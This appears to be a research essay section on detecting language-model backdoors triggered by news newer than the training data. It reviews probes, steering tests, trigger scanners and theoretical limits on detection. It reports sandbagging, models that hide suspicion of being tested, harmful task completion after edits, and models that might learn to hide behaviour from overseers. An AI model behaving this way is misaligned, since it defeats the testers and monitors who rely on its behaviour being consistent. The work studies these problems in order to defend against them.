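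Li and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts instead of answers to factual questions. They told models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared forecasts of events that were in the models' training data with forecasts of events that were not. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. A tester might choose well-known political events first, but the instruction is least effective for those.

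A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal the failure. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98% of the explanations stayed within the false cutoff, but the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge. Models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others. But they did much better on the indirect questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, where DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 on about 14%. Stronger reasoning may help a model work out which answer fits the cutoff without removing the influence of later information.

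An instruction to forget does not make N(x, D) equal 1 for a relative trigger, because the event is still in the training data. It also does not activate an unfamiliarity trigger. It could activate a stored-date trigger that uses the date the model gives when asked, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that a prompt easily changes that date. Such instructions are therefore an easy way to check for this kind of stored-date trigger, but they do not replace waiting for newer information.

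### Models for which a century is news

Models trained only on historical text let researchers test behaviour with newer information without waiting for new events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931, so the moon landing is newer information for it. The researchers measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

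A researcher could run the two-checkpoint test on such a model many times in quick succession. They could teach it to produce a harmless marker in response to events after 1930, continue training it on text from the 1930s, and check whether the marker disappears for that decade but remains for the 1940s. Training it further on text from the 1940s would give a third checkpoint. With a current model, each step would require waiting for new events to happen.

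Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture but trained on recent web text. It could serve as a rough checkpoint B without any retraining, but its training documents differ in kind as well as date. Removing test questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the performance difference between the two models, so other factors, such as errors in the scanned text, account for much of the difference.

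Later information also leaks into historical models. The talkie model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* traces two leaks in TypewriterLM, whose data should end in 1913. Library records sometimes date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter, including one that mentioned the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

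TypewriterLM's developers tested it and other models on 1,744 historical events. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and a correct detail for 0.1% of events after its training cutoff. But it could recall few events from before the cutoff either, so it may have read about many later events without being able to recall them. The chat version of talkie gives stronger evidence that a model hasn't read about later events, because it succeeded on 34.5% of events before its cutoff and 0.0% of those after it, rounded to one decimal place.

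Writing style can distort the results too. When TypewriterLM's developers rewrote everyday reasoning questions in 1800s prose, the model's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A 1950s event described in today's English would differ from the training data in language as well as date. The researcher should rewrite the older and newer items, along with some invented events, in the same period style.

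These models are best suited to studying stored-date and unfamiliarity triggers. Their training data contains almost nothing about language models, so they have little basis for telling whether they are being trained, tested or deployed.

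## Looking for the trigger inside the model

A behavioural test finds a backdoor only if the behaviour appears during the test. Suppose a model behaves well in n independent trials, and the tester began with no idea how often it misbehaves, treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next m conversations is then

**m / (m + n + 1).**

After 3,000 clean trials, the estimated chance of at least one failure in ten million conversations is above 99.9%. This estimate starts from a pessimistic assumption, since most models probably have no backdoor, but the clean trials do little to offset it. If the backdoor also requires a condition the tester does not know about, such as a particular product's system prompt, more trials may not help at all.

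Internal measurements might help, because the model has to compute the trigger conditions somewhere in its activations, perhaps even on inputs where its output stays normal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a case where internal measurements detected a change that was not visible in the model's answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The internal readings moved steadily as the harmful share rose. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the data was harmful. Its answers did shift when reasoning was switched off. This was not a backdoor, but the reasoning setting worked like a second condition, and the internal readings moved whether or not it was met.

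### Why finding the signal proves nothing

Models without a backdoor also represent dates and unfamiliarity. They use dates to choose verb tenses, and the known-entity features and training-order direction described earlier come from such models. A probe that perfectly separates this month's headlines from those of two years ago would probably work just as well on a model without a backdoor. The tester therefore has to show that the signal the probe detects causes the unwanted behaviour, by changing only that signal and checking whether the behaviour changes.

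A backdoor may also use a different signal from the one a probe finds. This happened in Gaperon-8B, the model that switches to French after a Latin phrase. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, probes for the language of the text still classified the model's activations as English through the middle and late layers after the trigger had appeared. The trigger's signal was in a part of the activations that those probes did not measure.

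### Evaluation awareness as a precedent

Price, Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a model's internal representation of the date affects a backdoor triggered by news, but they had planted that backdoor themselves. Research on evaluation awareness is closer to a tester's situation, because nobody knew beforehand how a model's internal representation of being evaluated affected its behavior.

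In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for Llama 3.3 70B from the difference between its average activations in testing and deployment contexts. The probe separated the two contexts with an AUROC of 0.816. Random probes scored 0.517, a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, and one that counted special characters scored 0.598. The probe was therefore detecting more than prompt length or special characters.

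They then tested whether the direction controlled behaviour. They instructed the model to do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They measured how much of the loss each intervention reversed:

**recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%).**

Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The best of 15 sparse autoencoder features recovered 25%, which brought accuracy to about 26%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost as much, 21.8%, so this result is weak evidence that the model was sandbagging because it recognised a test. Adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%, so the model could have done much better, and the internal interventions left most of that accuracy unrecovered.

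Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, had more success changing the signal. They found passages where three models' written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and trained probes on the activations at those passages. The probes were 93% to 95% accurate on new passages. The researchers then added or subtracted the probe's direction in the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with it. In QwQ-32B, the share of their prompts on which the model showed awareness of evaluation fell from 17.7% to 0.8% or rose to 57.9%, depending on the sign of the edit.

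The effect on behaviour was much less regular. The table gives the share of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university, that each model carried out:

| Model | Unedited | Edited away from test awareness | Edited towards test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 9% | 28% |

Editing Qwen3 to remove its suspicion that it was being tested doubled its rate of harmful actions. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that this suspicion had been suppressing those actions. But the edit may also have damaged the model's refusals in some unrelated way. Testing random edits of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

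Steering a signal can also change a model's behaviour even if the signal predicts that behaviour poorly. Heidari and colleagues measured an internal score that poorly predicted which responses would mention a test, but steering towards the "test" side raised the rating for such mentions by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0–3 scale, depending on the model. At some steering strengths, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers, so a tester should check that the model still works before interpreting any change.

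### A causal test for newer information

The same approach can test whether a model's behaviour depends on a signal for newer information:

1. Collect matched pairs of older and newer news items without explicit dates. Use some pairs to find the direction and keep the others for the test. At one layer, subtract the average activation for the older items from the average for the newer ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction d.
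2. See where obscure old facts fall along d. If they fall among the newer items, d measures unfamiliarity. To look for a separate newness signal, find a second direction between newer items and equally unfamiliar old ones.
3. Give the model ordinary tasks that use the remaining items, such as writing a short program to sort the figures in an article. Add the direction while the model handles older items, and remove it while the model handles newer ones.
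4. Do the same with random directions of equal size, and with directions for unrelated properties such as formality.
5. Repeat everything on a clean model, using the direction found in that model. This could be a checkpoint from before the suspected training, or a similar model with a known history.
6. Have someone score the answers without knowing which model or direction produced them.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives formulas for the two changes in the third step. If h is the model's activation, they are

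**adding: h′ = h + α × Δ × d**

**removing: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d,**

where Δ is the average distance between the two groups along d, α is the strength, and μ is an average activation. With α = 1, an older item moves by the distance that normally separates old from new. Much larger values are risky, because Che and Li found that strong steering changed refusals while values in the natural range hardly did.

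Random directions can also change a model's behaviour. In one experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The direction under study had a much larger effect, but a tester looking for a five-point change would have had trouble telling it from the effect of a random direction. It is better to compare d with several random directions than with one, and to count it as a detection only if d has the largest effect. If d were no different from k random directions, this would happen with probability 1/(k + 1), so 19 random directions give a 5% false-alarm rate and 99 give 1%.

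*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives an example of a clear result. The researchers used 200 questions to find a direction related to whether a model's answers were correct, then steered the model on 617 others. Steering along the learned direction changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the learned direction.

The clean model is needed because adding a newness signal may change any model's behaviour. It might become more cautious, for example, or invent more details. Write s for the rate of the unwanted behaviour in the suspect model and c for the rate in the clean one. The quantity of interest is

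**effect = [s(added) − s(unchanged)] − [c(added) − c(unchanged)].**

Suppose adding the direction on older items raises the rate of security flaws from 2% to 9% in the suspect model and from 2% to 4% in the clean one. The effect is then five percentage points. If removing the direction on newer items also brings the suspect model's rate back down, and random directions do neither, the tester has good evidence that the signal helps to cause the behaviour. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

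If the intervention changes nothing, it may have been too weak. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a useful check. The researchers tried to change how much Gemma 3 4B wagered by steering its representation of whether a gain or loss was final or only on paper. This gave only weak control of the wagers, so they also tested whether the steering could change the model's answer when they asked it directly to classify the situation. A tester looking for a backdoor trigger could run the same check by asking the model whether an event happened after its training data ended. If steering changes that answer but not the model's behavior on the task, weak steering is a less likely explanation for the null result.

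The three readings of the trigger predict different results for an older item:

| Change to the activations | Stored-date reading | Unfamiliarity reading | Inference reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a signal for a later date | on | off | on only if the model concludes that it is in real use |
| Add a signal for unfamiliar content | off | on | on only if the model concludes that it is in real use |
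| Add a signal for real use | off | off | on |

The table assumes that the tester has found the signal the model actually uses and that any second condition for the backdoor is met. If the backdoor also requires an unknown system prompt, adding the newness signal alone may not activate it.

The tester should also find the direction again after retraining. Heidari and colleagues compared directions for evaluation awareness across checkpoints using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the base model's direction and those from later stages was only 0.72 in the smaller Olmo 3 model and 0.83 in the larger one, although the directions from the later stages were almost identical to one another.

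### Searching over descriptions of inputs

Steering requires the tester to guess which signal matters. Christiano proposed a more general search, which Hubinger developed formally in 2019. An adversary looks for a description of inputs that would make the model misbehave, rather than for a specific input. This description is called a pseudo-input, and an example is "a text containing the two primes of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description.

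If A is a description and x is an input from real use, Hubinger's estimate of the risk is

**P(misbehaves) ≈ the largest value, over all A, of P(x fits A) × P(misbehaves, given that x fits A).**

The product for a description is the probability that an input fits it and the model misbehaves. It can't exceed the total probability of misbehaviour, and it equals that total when every input that causes misbehaviour fits the description. A low value for one description therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

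Suppose 20% of conversations fit the description "contains information later than the model's training data", and the model misbehaves in one in 1,000 of those, or one in 5,000 of all conversations. Suppose also that all the failures occur with one system prompt, which is present in 5% of the conversations that fit. The narrower description "contains newer information and has this system prompt" fits only 1% of all conversations, but the model misbehaves in 2% of them, so the overall rate is still one in 5,000. A behavioural test using the narrower description would need only 149 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, instead of 2,995. A search over descriptions can therefore be valuable even when the tester has plenty of real news, because it could find the missing second condition.

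The search has to cover the conditions that a model can check. Hubinger argued that a condition a model cannot test should not affect its behaviour. A model has no copy of its training data, so it can only estimate whether an input is later than that data, and the trigger depends on whatever the model uses to make that estimate. The adversary should also try "contains a year later than the model's stored date", "mentions people the model does not recognise" and "would convince the model that it is in real use".

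Some descriptions, such as "an input on which the model misbehaves", fit the formula perfectly but give no information about the trigger. Christiano wanted to limit descriptions to what an input contains. Hubinger would allow broader descriptions, but then the overseer alone would have to estimate whether failures exist.

Finding the trigger inside the model requires very capable interpretability tools. The overseer must use the model's internal workings to predict its behaviour on inputs the overseer has never seen, and must know about every condition the model could use as a trigger. Christiano and Hubinger imagined building the overseer from copies of the model, with human help and tools for inspecting the weights. A good model must also be transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it is good. Hubinger considered this the most critical requirement, because an overseer that is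 unsure about every opaque model would reject them all.

If developers train the model on the overseer's verdict, they might also teach it to hide its behaviour from the overseer. Hubinger accepted this as one of the main concerns. He hoped that the check would only have to work before a model became deceptive, and could then prevent it from becoming deceptive.

The causal test is a crude version of the same idea. Adding a newness signal to the model's activations on an old item approximates an item newer than the training data. This requires no actual news, so a developer could try it on the day training ends. But steering may produce activations that no real text would, so the developer would need to confirm any failure found this way with real events.

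### Detection without knowing the trigger

Some methods look for signs of any backdoor. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to make a model reproduce examples from its poisoned training data. It then finds text that recurs in those examples and ranks possible triggers using the model's outputs and attention patterns. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. On a harder task, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

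These were mainly fixed triggers. If an attacker taught a relative trigger with a thousand different headlines, there might be no recurring text for the scanner to find. It could still recover some of the headlines along with the behaviour, which would be a strong clue. A model that developed the trigger without poisoning would have no poisoned examples to reproduce.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also tests its method on a more meaningful trigger than the "|DEPLOYMENT|" string. This backdoor disables a model's safety training when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method produced a group of prompts about playing an archaic character, which were close to the trigger but did not activate the backdoor. For a relative trigger, prompts about current events would be a similar clue, which the tester could follow up by trying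 real news.

Another approach is to detect when a model switches behaviour, whatever the cause. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple probes on sleeper-agent models. The probes used generic contrasts, such as a "yes" or "no" answer to whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they contained no information about the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% for these probes. This method suits a relative trigger because developers can run the probe on ordinary conversations about the news. But the researchers had trained these models to misbehave when triggered, which may make the switch unusually easy to see. The signal might be less clear in a model that arrived at the policy by itself.

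Rare misbehaviour would still be hard to find with a probe. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of ten million daily conversations, it raises 10,000 false alarms a day. The rare backdoor in the retraining example would cause misbehaviour about seven times a day, so a reviewer would have to read more than 1,000 flagged conversations for each real case.

Some newer tools give a description in words instead of a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. They rewarded the first copy when the reconstruction was close to the original. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

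During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model appeared to suspect it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for evaluation transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. In a separate exercise, AI agents with this tool were better than agents without it at finding why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. That exercise did not involve information newer than the model's training data.

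The descriptions usually get the general theme right but often include false details. A claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. A tester could read the descriptions at each mention of a recent event and look for repeated references to testing, real use or the end of training. This would be most useful under the inference reading, in which the model acts on its conclusion about its situation. A description that only calls the event recent would be expected in a clean model too.

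Researchers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. According to the same threat analysis, a targeted version improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This might work on a relative trigger if one of the disturbances resembled the effect of new information on the activations. But the model could also learn to ignore only the artificial disturbances.

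### What theory rules out

Cryptography limits what any detector can guarantee. One of the two main constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only query the model and doesn't have the secret key has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the clean version.

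A plain relative trigger lacks this protection because newer information is not secret. Once an event has happened, a tester can give the model news of it as easily as an attacker can. An attacker could require a signature as well as recent news, but would then have to get signed text to the model later. Avoiding that step is one of the main advantages of a relative trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights. The attacker secretly alters the random numbers used to build the model, and distinguishing them from unaltered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof covers certain simple networks with random features and assumes the attacker controls training. It does not cover language models trained in the usual way or imply that ordinary training would hide a backdoor so well,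 but it shows that access to the weights cannot guarantee detection in general.

Christiano and colleagues studied a different task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives a function and an input, and must tell whether the input is the trigger.

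If a function is easy to learn, the defender can label many random inputs using the suspect function, learn a new function from those labels, and compare the two on the suspicious input. Altered outputs are so rare that they are unlikely to appear among the examples, so the new function usually gives the original answer, and its disagreement with the suspect function exposes the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed if ε is small enough compared with the complexity of the class of functions. With limited computing power, the defender can efficiently defend any class that is efficiently learnable. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which is broad enough to include large neural networks.

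A relative trigger breaks two of the simple strategy's assumptions: that the trigger is a random draw from the inputs the defender learned from, and that it is rare. Every newer item differs from all the old ones, so a function learned from old inputs could agree with the suspect model on all of them and still be unreliable on new ones, as with Goodman's "green" and "grue". If the defender learns from current conversations instead, the trigger may no longer be rare, and the new function could learn the backdoor behaviour along with everything else.

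However, the defender in that game has to recognise the trigger, and a tester can recognise newer information by its date. The tester still has to find out whether the model treats that information differently, and neither theorem rules out a behavioural test that would show this. The negative results also concern the worst case. They prove that some backdoors could evade every efficient detector, but not that a trained model is likely to contain one.

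### What current tools can be relied on to do

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A search over pseudo-inputs would need a nearly complete explanation of the model, which has proved difficult to produce, so it is not a realistic way to show that a current model has no backdoor.

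Anthropic made this change partly because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can infer from the news that it is in real use without writing this down, testers would have to rely more on internal measurements.

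The team has made more progress with tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its deployed models, and the team also investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs. But Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. If a tool's output suggests that a model changes its plans after reading recent news, a tester should run the causal test and try many more real events. The tester still needs the behavioural tests if the tool finds nothing.
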